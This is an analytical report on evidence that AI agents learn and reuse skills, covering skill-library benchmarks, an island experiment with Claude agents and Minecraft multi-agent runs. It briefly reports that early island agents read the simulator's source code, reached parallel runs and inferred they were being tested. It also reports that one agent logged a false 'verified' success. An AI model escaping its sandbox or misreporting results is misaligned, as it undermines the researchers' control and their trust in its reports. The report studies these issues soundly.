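*EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) stores written instructions and tests them before keeping them. In the tested version, Claude Opus 4.5 answered a batch of training questions. A second agent compared the failed attempts with the correct answers and proposed a new skill or a change to an old one, and a third agent wrote the skill folder. The system then scored the new set of skills on separate validation questions and kept it only if it beat the weakest of the best sets so far.

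On OfficeQA, a set of 246 questions about US Treasury bulletins, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 65.8% with 24 training questions and to 64.5% with 36. A library that combined skills from several runs reached about 68%. On SealQA, where web searches return conflicting results, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 38.7%.

The transfer test is closer to the definition of reuse. The researchers gave one folder written for SealQA, unchanged, to an agent working on BrowseComp, another set of web research questions. The folder's rules include checking at least three independent sources and trying at least three search phrasings before giving up. Accuracy on 128 questions rose from 43.5% to 48.8%, or about seven more correct answers.

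The stored skill slightly improved the results on a new task, but it probably didn't save computation because of the extra searching. The researchers don't report how often the agent followed the rules. The OfficeQA results come from one run per configuration, and the validation set had only 17 questions, so one lucky answer could move a score by about six points.

### Skills that models write for themselves

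SkillsBench is less encouraging. It has 87 tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science, each with a skill folder that people selected and checked. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, these curated folders raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On three combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own folders:

| Agent | No folder | Written by the agent | Curated by people |
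|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did worse with their own skill folders than without any. *SoK* (2026) summarises an earlier version of the benchmark, in which the loss was only 1.3 points.

In *SkillsBench*, Li and colleagues read a small sample of agent logs. In 10 of 12 logs from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never mentioned its skill folder, so the folder's contents did not affect the result. In one Claude Code task, the agent used up the run writing the folder and never delivered a solution. In another task, the agent followed a false warning about units in the folder and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand, although the benchmark later accepted that reading of the units too. In the clearest success,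 the folder listed the exact items that the test would check, so this was not proper reuse.

The agents wrote these folders before attempting the task, under instructions not to solve it. The experiment therefore tests advice written in advance, not retained experience. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for investment tasks, had a similar result and notes that skills might still help if agents could test and correct them over many episodes. *Skill∞* (2026) supports this, as its automatically optimised skills scored 60.7% on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% for curated skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for skills an agent wrote for itself.

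### When stored experience gets in the way

More experience is not always better. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *LifelongAgentBench*, gave agents a long series of tasks and put records of their most recent successes into the context. The table shows the success rate of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, by the number of records:

| Tasks | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
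| Database | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Operating system | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Knowledge graph | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.33 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |

The database records helped greatly, and most of the gain came from the first four. Some of the gain may have come from the model learning how to format an answer. On the operating system tasks, which have longer records, the model did worse with 32 records than with four. Stronger models gained less. Qwen2.5 32B fell from solving 82% of the database tasks with no records to 71% with four, while Llama 3.1 70B improved from 81% to 90%.

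Zheng and colleagues attribute the losses to irrelevant information and overlong contexts. To counter this, they divided the records into groups, had the model answer once for each group and took a vote among the answers. With 16 database records, this raised the small model's success rate from 0.61 to 0.75. However, according to *LIMBO* (2026), this method uses more tokens in total than giving the model all the records at once.

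### Libraries that nobody calls

LEGO-Prover, the theorem-proving system with more than 20,000 stored results, writes proofs for the proof checker Isabelle and saves lemmas, small proved statements that can serve as steps in larger proofs. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined its published logs in *Library Learning Doesn't*. Only 1,233 lemmas had been in the model's input when it solved a problem, and it reused only one lemma word for word, in two solutions. A search for lemma names found six reuses. In a small test on 12 problems, the system solved one fewer when the researchers prevented lemmas from passing between problems.

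They also reran TroVE, which saves Python functions while answering mathematics questions. Across 3,201 questions, it successfully reused a saved function only three times. The two functions it reused tested for square numbers and primes. Accuracy was higher in three of the four subject areas tested when reuse was removed and the number of attempts per question stayed the same.

Their 2025 study also looked for adapted lemmas. LEGO-Prover did borrow from the lemmas it retrieved, but there was no sign that it borrowed from the same lemma for more than one problem. The study attributes the library's apparent benefit to LEGO-Prover's higher cost per attempt. With GPT-4o and 50 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of a sample of problems, while a simpler method without a library solved 23.1%. But each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much, and at equal cost LEGO-Prover solved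 23.8%, compared with 23.1% for the simpler method.

### What goes with real reuse

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than their headline results suggest, because the tasks, checks and search methods differ.

Reuse is more common when tasks share parts. Most Minecraft tools require a crafting table, and each of the 22 database operations in LifelongAgentBench came up at least 20 times in 500 tasks. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that TroVE's mathematics questions were too varied for reuse, and that standard Python libraries already covered what the questions had in common.

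A check has to test whether an item is useful as well as correct. Isabelle verified LEGO-Prover's lemmas, but a true lemma may not help in any other proof. EvoSkill scored new skills on questions outside the training batch, and Shi and colleagues' agent tested its merges on other recent tasks. A "cook meat" program should also work with pork, and in a place without a furnace, before it enters the library.

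Retrieval works better when items are selected by what they do. Shi and colleagues' planner searches for the result it needs, while Zheng and colleagues supplied whatever the agent had done most recently. Choosing the right skill is harder in a large library. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites work in which agents with larger libraries failed because they picked the wrong skill. In SkillsBench, scores rose 18 to 19 points on tasks with one to three curated skills and 10 points on tasks with four or more.

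A saved skill is also less useful if the model can quickly produce it again. Curated folders added 28.8 points in natural science, where tasks often depend on specialised procedures, but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Cooking in Minecraft recurs often and is easy to check, which favours reuse, but a current model can probably write the program from scratch quickly. A note of where the cows graze or of the harness's time limit for programs would be more useful, since the model could not have learned either from its training text.

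## Testing whether experience caused the skill

Finding out whether an agent would have failed without a note takes a comparison, because a log can only show that the agent opened the note and then succeeded. *Is this machine playing?* (October 2026), by Nathan Cloos, Antonio Norelli and four colleagues at MIT, provides a good model. They left agents alone on a simulated island for 30 hours and then tested what the agents could do. In some cases they also erased part of an agent's memory files and tested the agent again.

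The experiment tests whether agents pick up techniques that nobody taught them, such as a way of making more building blocks, and whether experience is the cause. It does not test hunting or cooking, because the island has no animals, food or hunger.

### Thirty hours on the island

The main experiment had 13 agents, all called Eko. Each ran on Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and was alone on its own copy of the island. The island has raised platforms of different heights, two high points called the Peak and the Spire, twelve blocks, a rock and a ring. The agent could move, jump, stop, pick up an object, place it or throw it. It received text instead of images, giving the name, position and size of every object on the island, so it did not need to scout.

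The designers hid one rule for the agents to find. When the rock hits something hard enough, up to eight new blocks appear.

Every hour, the harness started a new session with an empty context and put every object back in its original place. Only the agent's workspace folder carried over, so anything the agent knew about earlier sessions had to come from it. The folder held two memory files, one for events and one for knowledge and techniques, along with any notes or programs the agent had written. At the start of each session, the harness loaded the whole knowledge file but only a one-sentence summary of each event.

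The resets also kept the agents busy. Without them, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops.

The researchers also had to isolate the agents. In early runs, some agents read the world's source code, some found parallel runs and interacted with them, and others worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment. An agent that reads a rule in the source code has not learned it from experience, so in the final runs each agent could see only its own files and reach only its own island.

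### What the prompts asked for

The first message to the agent was "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, the harness sent the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Five minutes before each reset, it prompted the agent to update its memory files. A file named SOUL.md described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring and learning.

The designers asked the agent to explore and to keep notes. In one caption, they write that it was asked "to be curious and to explore". But they did not tell the agent that the rock can produce blocks or that jumping can improve a throw.

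An audit should list two weaker hints. The template for the knowledge file included instructions for agents to separate verified facts from hypotheses and to write down what would confirm or refute each hypothesis, which encourages experiments. The new blocks also appeared in the observations as "ImpactBlock", a name that suggests where they come from.

The agents used the 30 hours very differently. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in its second hour and the latest in its thirtieth. Four built a tower of at least ten blocks. Agent 12 spent most of its time laying out figures on the ground, including a butterfly and a sailboat. Agent 9 spelled its name in blocks, arranged other blocks in a triangle like bowling pins, and rolled the rock at them.

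### Experienced agents against new ones

After the 30 hours, the researchers gave each of the 13 agents four tasks, allowing one hour per task in a fresh copy of the island. They gave the same tasks to 13 new agents, whose memory files contained only the template instructions. Both groups used the same model, weights and harness. The experienced agents had not known that these tasks were coming, so the comparison closely follows the working test of learning.

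| Task | Agents with 30 hours of experience | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the highest number was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the highest number was 6 |
| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire quickly without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
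| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores, but two agents reached only 4 blocks | Similar scores, and every agent got above 4 blocks |

In the first task, two towers is a natural dividing line because the island starts with twelve blocks, enough for two towers of five. To build a third, an agent has to make new blocks with the rock.

Ten of the 26 agents crossed this line. If experience made no difference, those ten would fall into the two groups at random, like ten marked cards in a pack of 26 that a dealer splits into two hands. With C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, the chance that eight or more of them land in the experienced group is:

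**[C(13,8) × C(13,2) + C(13,9) × C(13,1) + C(13,10)] / C(26,10) = 109,967 / 5,311,735 = 0.021**

An equally uneven split in favour of the new agents would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided p-value is twice the one-sided value, or about 0.04. It comes from this report's own Fisher's exact test on the counts in the paper. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about four times in a hundred. That is moderate evidence, but it would not be significant after a strict correction for trying four tasks, which lowers the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125.

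The same test is less conclusive for the throwing task. "More than half" means at least seven failures among the new agents. Seven failures against three would give a p-value of 0.23, and the p-value would fall below 0.05 only with nine or more. The time each agent needed contains more information than a count of failures, so testing the times could give a clearer result.

New agents could also make discoveries during the test itself. One of them built two towers and said this was the most it could build with twelve blocks. It then went to fetch the rock, for fun, and noticed that a new block had appeared. It threw the rock hard to see whether this would happen again, and it did. The rock knocked over one of its towers, which it had to rebuild, but it finished with five and started thinking about a sixth. So the 30 hours gave the experienced agents a head start on an ability that new agents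 could also acquire. The researchers suggest that an agent may likewise be able to learn all it needs for the tallest tower task within the hour.

The test island was the same as the practice island, which weakens the comparison. Agent 9's notes include a ten-step route up the Spire with exact coordinates, which would help it carry objects to the top but would be useless on an island with different hills. The difference between 10.3 and 3.5 objects therefore reflects knowledge of the place as well as technique. The rock technique should work on any island with the same physics, and a test on a second island with a new layout would check this.

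### Deleting one technique at a time

The comparison between groups shows that something in the memory files helped, but not what. To find out, the researchers edited the files:

1. They chose one agent and one piece of knowledge in its files.
2. They made a copy of the agent and erased every mention of that knowledge from both memory files, leaving the rest in place.
3. They gave the intact agent and the edited copy the same four tasks, with five one-hour runs for each task.
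4. They compared the two sets of scores on each task.

The researchers erased the rock technique from Agent 2's files. The intact agent built six towers on average, while the edited copy built two, which is as many as the original twelve blocks allow. Scores on the other three tasks did not change. If the edit had just made the files confusing, the agent would probably have done worse on those tasks too.

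The researchers erased Agent 1's note about jumping before a throw. The intact agent landed a block on the Spire after 60 seconds, while the edited copy needed 19 minutes. In another task, however, the edited copy got more objects onto the Spire. The researchers think it went back to carrying objects up and placing them, which is slower than throwing but more reliable. If so, the note was accurate and useful but still led the intact agent to choose the wrong method for that task.

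For Agent 7, they erased a belief that was false, and the agent built taller towers.

#### How much the deletions prove

The researchers compared the scores with a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all ten runs and checks whether one version's runs tend to rank higher. The ten ranks can be divided between the two versions, five each, in 252 ways, and in only two of these does every run of one version rank above every run of the other. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/252, or about 0.008.

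Three agents and four tasks gave twelve comparisons. A strict correction for all twelve would require a p-value below 0.004, which five runs per version can't produce, however large the effect. Correcting only for the three comparisons the deletions targeted is fairer and gives a threshold of 0.017, which is achievable with five runs.

The number of agents is a bigger limitation. The researchers selected these three, and they point out that the five runs are repeated tests of one agent's memory, not five separate histories. The result for Agent 2 is good evidence that its note about the rock led it to build more towers, but much weaker evidence about what such notes do for agents in general. A test of the general effect should count each agent once. If a deletion had no effect, each agent would be as likely to do better as worse. Three agents that all got worse would give a two-sided p-value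 of 0.25, and it would take six to get below 0.05.

An edited agent also differs from one that never had the technique because it still has the rest of its notes, which may give it the impression that it already knows the island. Two of the 13 new agents got past two towers, so they must have found the rock technique within the hour. The edited Agent 2 averaged only two towers over its five runs. Five runs are too few to show that its other notes held it back, but a deletion test should include new agents for comparison, as this study did.

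#### What a deletion would show about cooking

The same method can separate recall from learning in Minecraft. If an assessor erases an agent's note that furnaces cook beef, the agent will almost certainly keep cooking, because it already knew that. If the assessor instead erases the note about the time limit for eight pieces, which the agent learned, it will probably start leaving some of the beef raw again.

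The deletion has to cover every copy of what the agent learned. In the DeepMind run, erasing the warning about the crafting command would have changed little, because the fix was also in hundreds of programs. An assessor should search saved programs, comments, chat logs and other agents' files as well as the notes.

### False beliefs in memory files

Agent 7 had the rock technique in its memory but was among the weakest tower builders in the experienced group, and a shortage of blocks could not explain this. Its files also contained the belief that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased this belief, the agent's score for the tallest tower rose significantly. According to the website for *Is this machine playing?*, a false belief about placing blocks cut one agent's tower count by an order of magnitude.

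Agent 12 made a more serious mistake. It measured the height of its jump as about 0.02 metres and recorded this as verified in its knowledge file. It concluded that jumping was useless for climbing, and later added the advice "Climbing is a dead end". Agent 9's measurements show that a jump lifts the body by more than 6 metres. Perhaps Agent 12 read its position before it had left the ground or after it had landed. It never stood on a raised platform in 30 hours or in the tests that followed, although the other twelve agents all recorded how to get onto one by jumping and moving at the same time.

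A belief like this can last because an agent that holds it avoids the one action that would disprove it. The template included an instruction to correct a belief as soon as the agent had disproved it, but Agent 12 stopped looking for evidence. The agents also rarely deleted anything, and their memory files grew throughout the run.

Agents did correct some errors. Agent 9 had recorded as a fact that nobody could place the rock, but it tried again from higher up and succeeded. It then used the rock as a step to the top of the Spire.

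Agent 10 found a mistake by checking its own numbers. Its program for juggling two blocks had reported ten perfect cycles, and the agent had built a monument to the achievement. Later it extended the test to 50 cycles, and the program reported success after 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The agent realised that after the first cycle it had been grabbing each block again within a fraction of a second of releasing it. It added a pause, completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds, rewrote its instructions and logged the earlier record as invalid.

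If the researchers had stopped the run an hour earlier, the memory file would still have listed juggling as unsolved, and in the middle of that hour it would have recorded a "bulletproof" success that never happened. An assessor should therefore check any claim an agent labels "verified" against the record of positions and times.

These errors varied between agents, and some agents recorded none. The researchers suggest letting agents share their notes, so that one agent's experience can correct another's errors. An agent that reads "jumping is useless" in one file and a route up the Spire in another has a reason to test the claim. Sharing could also spread a false belief if other agents accept it without testing it.

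### A throw the designers did not know about

The designers had planned the rock technique, but they did not know that an agent could throw a block much higher by releasing it during a jump. Without a jump, even a full-speed throw does not reach the top of the Spire.

Agent 1 had already measured how high a block went when thrown straight up from a standing position. In its sixth hour, it jumped, waited 0.20 seconds and threw a block. It had predicted a height of about 26, but the block reached 32.

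The agent might have released the block from higher up, or the block might have kept some of the agent's upward speed. The agent saw that it could distinguish these explanations by throwing the block while falling. The release point would still be above the ground, but the agent would be moving downwards, so the throw should come out lower than usual if the block kept some of the agent's speed.

| Straight upward throw | Highest point of the block |
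|---|---|
| Standing | 19.55 |
| While rising, 0.20 seconds after the jump command | 32.24 |
| While falling, 0.35 seconds after the jump command | 16.27 |

The falling throw was even lower than the standing one, which a higher release point can't explain. The agent saved the rule in its knowledge file. In the next hour it tested different delays, and the earliest release, at 0.10 seconds, sent the block to almost 44.

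The source code confirms the explanation. It calculates the speed and direction of a thrown object as:

**throw in the chosen direction (speed up to 10) + 6 upwards + 0.35 × the agent's own velocity**

The agent identified the third term but did not measure the 0.35. It later predicted that a block thrown from a high platform would reach 54, but the block reached 62. It also called 0.10 seconds the optimal delay without trying a shorter one.

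The researchers did not know about the third term because GPT-5.5 had added it while generating the island's code from their description. The prompts could not have revealed the technique, since nobody who wrote them knew about it. The model must have seen the general idea many times in its training text, because school physics teaches that a thrown object keeps the thrower's motion. But many games ignore this, so the agent had to find out that this island's code included it.

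In the paper, seven agents recorded in their memory files that they combined a jump with a throw for extra range or angle. Six met a stricter standard by explaining that the object takes on some of the body's velocity and running a test that ruled out a higher release point as the cause. An agent can use the trick without understanding it, which would explain why the counts differ. The six made the discovery between the fifth and twenty-third hours. Agent 5 suspected it in its sixth hour, dropped the idea, and confirmed it 17 hours later.

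Agents on two smaller models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, ran for only ten hours, with 13 agents on each model, and none found the technique. Only three of the 13 Opus agents had found it by then, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Without the curiosity file, and with other models

To see how much the description of a curious character mattered, the researchers ran five more agents on Opus 4.7 without SOUL.md. They also cut the added system prompt down to the workspace's location, the fact that it persists, and how to fetch the list of commands. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities these agents took up.

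The curiosity file was therefore probably not the main source of the behaviour. But five agents are too few to detect a moderate difference, and some of the encouragement remained. The agents still received an instruction from the harness to continue doing whatever they wanted, and the memory files still came with instructions about techniques and hypotheses. This comparison also covers only what the agents did on the island, so it doesn't show whether they learned as much without the file.

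Changing the model made a much larger difference. The researchers ran five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 for 30 hours each, all with the full prompt and the curiosity file. Both groups did far fewer kinds of things. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded laying out a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten agents recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or editing files.

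The same curious character and the same island were not enough to make GPT-5.5 or Kimi show the variety seen in the Opus agents. Each model ran in its own company's coding assistant, Codex for GPT-5.5 and Kimi Code for Kimi, so the difference may come from the model or from this harness.

### Were the agents following the prompt or copying people?

A sceptic can object that the agents explored because they were told in their prompt that they loved exploring. The sceptic can also point out that the model has read about people doing the same activities, such as playing basketball, bowling, building memorials and drawing constellations. Agent 12 also wrote a program to lay out a Christmas tree, which is just as familiar.

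The researchers accept part of this. In *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026), Cloos explains that the team wanted as few constraints as possible, to see what the agents would do without instructions. The experiment had fewer constraints than most, but it still had some. *MIT Technology Review reports AI agents invented games, drawings when left alone* (2026) quotes Phillip Isola, another of the researchers, who goes further. He says that the system did not "suddenly magically decide to play", and that it is an artefact that learned from human culture and that engineers at Anthropic trained before it reached the island.

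This answer means giving up the idea that the games came from nowhere, but the paper's argument doesn't depend on it. The argument is that memorised examples can't explain everything, because the agents learned about a world they had never seen and did better once they had that knowledge. That is convincing for the rock technique, which depends on a rule the designers made up, but it doesn't apply to the choice of activities. Nothing about the island makes bowling more likely than any other use of a rock and ten blocks, and human culture is the obvious reason the agents chose it.

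The objection also does little to weaken the main comparison, because the new agents ran on the same model and had the same curiosity file as the experienced ones. If the prompt or the model's knowledge of people were enough to produce 10.3 objects on the Spire, the new agents should have done as well.

### Playing and learning are separate claims

The claim that the agents played is based on four features the researchers took from earlier work on play in people and animals. The agents made up their own rules, returned to activities in new forms, used objects to stand for other things, and pursued goals for their own sake. For instance, one agent hopped around a circle of eight blocks, following a rule that it must not touch the ground.

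The researchers had a language model count such episodes in the records of the 23 runs with the full prompt on Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. It found 682, an average of 38 per run for Opus, 15 for GPT-5.5 and 22 for Kimi. The judge could report that a run had none, and it had to cite an action on the island for each episode, since talk alone did not count. Its decisions still depend on how it interprets the agent's words. For example, a circle of blocks counts as a clock face largely because the agent wrote that it was one.

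Gordon Burghardt, a psychologist whose criteria for play the paper uses, agrees that the behaviour meets some of them, according to *MIT Technology Review reports AI agents invented games, drawings when left alone*. Other researchers want more evidence about the agents' cognition and motivation before they call it play. The paper leaves open whether the agents experience anything like fun.

The claim about learning rests on scores, so it doesn't depend on whether experts think the agents played. Agent 2 built six towers with its note about the rock and two without it.

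Even proof that the agents learned would not show that play taught them. The researchers write that play triggers learning, but they compared agents that had spent 30 hours on the island with agents that had spent none. Those hours included both games and plain measurement, such as timing how fast the body walks. Agent 12 was one of the most inventive at drawing, producing a new figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, but it never learned to climb. Adding a third group of agents that spent the same 30 hours on experiments assigned by the designers would show whether free play teaches more than ordinary practice.

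## Reading the group survival runs of 2026

No published project appears to report hunting, cooking and scouting together as skills that its agents learned without instruction, though some come close. In *CODE-SHARP* (2026), a skill named EatFood has the agent find and kill cows until its food level is full, but the agent gets a reward for it. *ASIWorld* (2026) describes a shared survival world in which characters need food and rest, but the researchers specified the agents' tasks. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) includes a Minecraft task, Cook Meat, in which the agent builds a furnace, kills an animal and cooks it. However, the designers name the whole activity, put three cows beside the starting position and supply a stone sword, so the agent doesn't need to scout and has little to decide.

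The best candidates for skills learned without instruction are two Minecraft runs from October 2026, in which groups of agents had to feed themselves while pursuing a wider goal that did not mention food. In the DeepMind run by Faldor and colleagues, four agents had to kill the Ender Dragon. In Civ50, Y Combinator and Olam Labs, which builds multi-agent environments for AI developers, asked 50 agents to build a civilisation.

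Agents don't always look after themselves in such worlds. Euronews (2026) reported on an experiment that gave each of several models its own simulated society. The GPT-5 Mini agents committed only two crimes but failed to take the actions they needed to survive, and all died within seven days. All the Claude agents survived.

### Four agents and a dragon

The DeepMind agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon. Each was a general-purpose coding agent with the tools it would use for software work, including web search and a memory that was part private and part shared by the team. They played in a random world on Easy difficulty. The paragraph about the goal left the players to "decide how to share the work". The agents also had instructions, the same for any environment, to test new tools on short tasks and write down what they learned so that they would not meet the same obstacle twice.

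The designers also supplied web search, which an agent could use to look up a guide. None of the agents' game programs made a network request or referred to a web source, and the agents mentioned no web source in chat. This suggests that they did not look up guides, but the search tool was separate from the game programs, so the record of its use would be better evidence.

The team needed materials from the Nether, a dangerous second dimension, to open a portal to the End, where the dragon lives.

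| Time since the first program | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | An agent named janesick proposes a division of labour |
| 1 h 42 min | The team lights a portal to the Nether |
| 5 h 30 min | The shared chest holds 15 ender pearls, one of the materials |
| 10 h 46 min | janesick calculates where to look for the portal to the End |
| 13 h 17 min | The portal to the End is open |
| About 21 h | auratian points out that crystals keep healing the dragon |
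| 27 h 14 min | The dragon dies, after 2,783 programs and 605 deaths |

#### How the agents divided the work

Within a minute of janesick's proposal, auratian answered with a different plan, and gyldenia replied "Copy that!" Soon gyldenia was looking for food, beds and flint, while bulicame went down for diamonds, janesick smelted iron and made tools, and auratian prepared the portal. They partly kept to these roles. For example, gyldenia kept gathering food and supplies but later also destroyed six of the ten crystals.

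No designer assigned these roles, although the line about sharing the work suggested that the agents should have some. An agent in a group can also receive instructions from its teammates. If gyldenia looked for food because another agent had proposed it, gyldenia was following an instruction even though nobody had instructed the team to search. An assessor should therefore say whether a claim is about one agent or the whole group.

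#### How they got food

The only food Faldor and colleagues name is bread, which gyldenia gathered in the first two hours. They don't describe any hunting or cooked meals. A Minecraft player can find bread in village chests or make it from wheat, without killing an animal or using a furnace. The agents did use a furnace, but the paper mentions it only for smelting iron.

The agents also had little need to become good at feeding themselves. Hunger cannot kill a player on Easy difficulty, and a player who dies returns with a full hunger bar. With 605 deaths in the run, each agent died once every 11 minutes on average. The run is good evidence that a team will look for food without being asked, but it doesn't show that the team hunted or cooked. DeepMind kept every program with its output, so searching those records for attacks on animals and for meat in furnaces could show whether it did.

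#### How they scouted

The evidence for scouting is much better. An Eye of Ender is an item that flies towards the nearest stronghold, the underground structure that contains the portal to the End. janesick threw one eye, recorded its position every 50 milliseconds, and did the same from a second place. Each throw gives a line on the map:

**position = starting point + distance × direction**

The first line began at (17.5, −164.5), ran in the direction (0.324, −0.946), and met the second line after 1,280 blocks, at (432, −1376). The portal room was 43 blocks from that point. The team then carried twelve eyes there from the village, 1.3 km away.

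This covers all four steps of scouting. Minecraft players have long found strongholds by finding where two lines cross, so janesick probably recalled the method, but it can't have recalled the location because the game generated the world at random.

#### What they shared and reused

The agents shared lessons, warnings and locations through the game's chat and the shared memory. After a Ghast, a flying monster that shoots fireballs, destroyed a pile of dropped items, auratian posted a rule for the whole team. Two minutes later, janesick added the cause and a fix. When auratian drowned while carrying all twelve eyes, it and janesick each told bulicame exactly where the eyes were and when they would vanish. bulicame picked them up with two and a half minutes left.

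The agents kept 146 pieces of code and data available between programs, including 42 helper functions. One helper kept a player afloat in water and another counted items. The most widely used piece, a counter that made leftover code stop after its program had run out of time, appears in 1,519 programs (55%). The workaround for Mineflayer's crafting command appears in 24%.

These numbers show that the agents retrieved the code, ran it and did so in many different tasks, which easily meets the first three conditions for reuse. The fourth condition, that the result was better or used fewer resources than starting fresh, can't be tested directly because there was no team without the helpers for comparison. The logs could still provide a rough check. Overall, 22% of programs ended in an error. If crafting programs with the workaround failed less often than those without it, that would suggest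 that sharing it helped, though the programs may also have differed in other ways.

The most reused code deals with the harness rather than survival, as one would expect from a model whose training already covered Minecraft well. That training included how to make an iron pickaxe, but the model had to learn during the runs that old code kept running in this set-up.

Much of the team's cleverest play was probably recalled rather than discovered. To collect ender pearls, the agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high, too low for the monsters that drop the pearls. They also jumped into the void to leave the End, which Faldor and colleagues note human players do too. But although guides to the dragon fight routinely explain that crystals heal the dragon, the team had been able to enter the End for more than seven hours before auratian pointed this out. Either the agents failed to use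 something the model knew, or they had known it and lacked a way to reach the crystals. Asking the model how the dragon heals before the run would have helped show whether the agents discovered this or recalled it late.

### What one success can show

The dragon's death proves that this system can finish Minecraft under these conditions. It says little about how often the system would do so. If the true success rate is *p*, one attempt succeeds with probability *p*. A two-sided 95% confidence interval leaves out the low values of *p* at which a result this good would have less than a 2.5% chance. For one success in one attempt, those are the values below 2.5%, so the interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. (A one-sided 95% bound would be 5%.)

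More successes would narrow the interval quickly. If all *n* attempts succeed, the lower limit is:

**0.025^(1/*n*)**

This gives 29% for three successes in three attempts and 69% for ten in ten. Faldor and colleagues do report that this was their first launch, which rules out earlier unreported failures with the same set-up.

The number of successes also doesn't measure learning. Even if teams killed the dragon in ten out of ten runs, that would not show whether their notes helped. Researchers would need to compare teams that start in a new world with notes from an earlier run to teams that start with an empty memory. The Cook Meat task has this kind of comparison, although its designers asked for the skill. The researchers count the steps an agent needs with and without access to the skills it wrote earlier.

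A laboratory could afford to repeat the DeepMind run. At list prices, the tokens the four players used up to the win cost about $520 at the introductory rate or $1,040 at the standard rate. Including the fifth agent, which observed and reported on the game, and another day of activity after the win, the total was about $810 or $1,620. These are customer prices, not DeepMind's own costs.

Ending the test when the team lights the Nether portal would cost even less. The team lit the portal after 6% of the time it took to kill the dragon. If spending was roughly even throughout the run, that part cost about $65 at the standard rate, so ten runs with notes and ten without would cost about $1,300. Researchers could compare how long each team took to light the portal and how much food it had gathered by then.

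### Fifty agents and a shortage of food

The goal in Civ50 was "Build a thriving civilization", and the run lasted three hours, or about nine game days. The agents ran on GPT-6.1 Sol. Their harness, built on Mineflayer's scripting tools, let them observe the world, remember things, act, exchange messages and write scripts. They also had a directory of all their names and a shared computer for files.

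The colony spread out to explore and cut down almost every tree near the starting point within 90 seconds. Ada became the leader because it was first in the directory, so the hierarchy was not a purely social development. If the designers shuffled the directory and the first name always became the leader, the order of the list would explain who led. The roles in *Project Sid* also depended on something the designers had written, the goal of the village.

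#### The dawn hunters

On the first night, Ada wrote in the settlement plan that an agent named Tamsin would coordinate food and "dawn hunting", with Hugo and Rafe as the hunters. Ada also told the colony to keep breeding pairs of livestock, sensible farming advice that probably came from the model's training text.

The published files contain no record of a catch, but they do contain a hint of what happened to one of the hunters. An agent named Ines kept a list of hungry and injured agents, and one version has the time 2387. If this is the game's clock, which divides a day into 24,000 units, Ines wrote that version two minutes after a day began. It links Rafe to the rescue of Orla, an agent that was close to death about 190 blocks from the main store. Basil has the same health as in Ada's plan and only one point less on its hunger bar, so Ines probably wrote this version on the morning of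 the planned hunt.

The action log could show whether Hugo or Rafe went on to kill an animal. Without it, there is evidence of a plan to hunt, but not of any of the four steps of a hunt. Nobody outside the colony had asked for hunting by name.

#### The kitchen furnace

Ada's plan gives coordinates for a kitchen furnace. Ada repeated them in a later memo about food and told the agents to cook any fish before distributing it. About 64 minutes into the run, Ines approved one cooked cod for Lorcan, whose hunger bar was at 3, and told Lorcan to take the fish from a chest at the farm, eat it and confirm the result.

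Cooked cod in a chest is fairly good evidence that an agent cooked something, but it doesn't show which agent or whether it used the kitchen furnace. An approval alone doesn't show that any food was cooked. The fact that furnaces cook fish was surely in the model's training data. Setting up a shared kitchen was more of a choice, though shared kitchens are also a familiar idea.

#### The ration ledger

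Ines handled requests for food and recorded what went into and out of the chests. Y Combinator describes the result as a pseudo-government, with written rules, permits and appointed operators. The agents sent about 5,900 messages, or 39 per agent per hour, compared with 2 in the DeepMind run. 快科技's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), a Chinese news report on the run, says that four agents once spent 11 minutes deciding who should be the only one to fertilise a wheat field.

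Some of the rules look like lessons from experience. Ada told Ines to check an agent's inventory and confirm that it had eaten before marking it as served, because a record of a pickup was not enough. Another rule was to reserve food in a chest for a named agent and never throw it into a crowd. The colony may have adopted these rules after food went to the wrong agent. To count them as retained experience, an assessor would have to find the earlier incidents in the log and check that fewer rations went missing afterwards.

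The food readings that Ada and Ines wrote down show how serious the shortage was:

| When | Hunger bar, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| First night, Ada's plan | Basil 6, Tamsin 15, Esme 16 |
| Ines's list, probably the next morning | Orla 4, Basil 5, Noor 6, Felix 13, Otto 14 |
| After the third night | Lorcan 3, Ada 9 |

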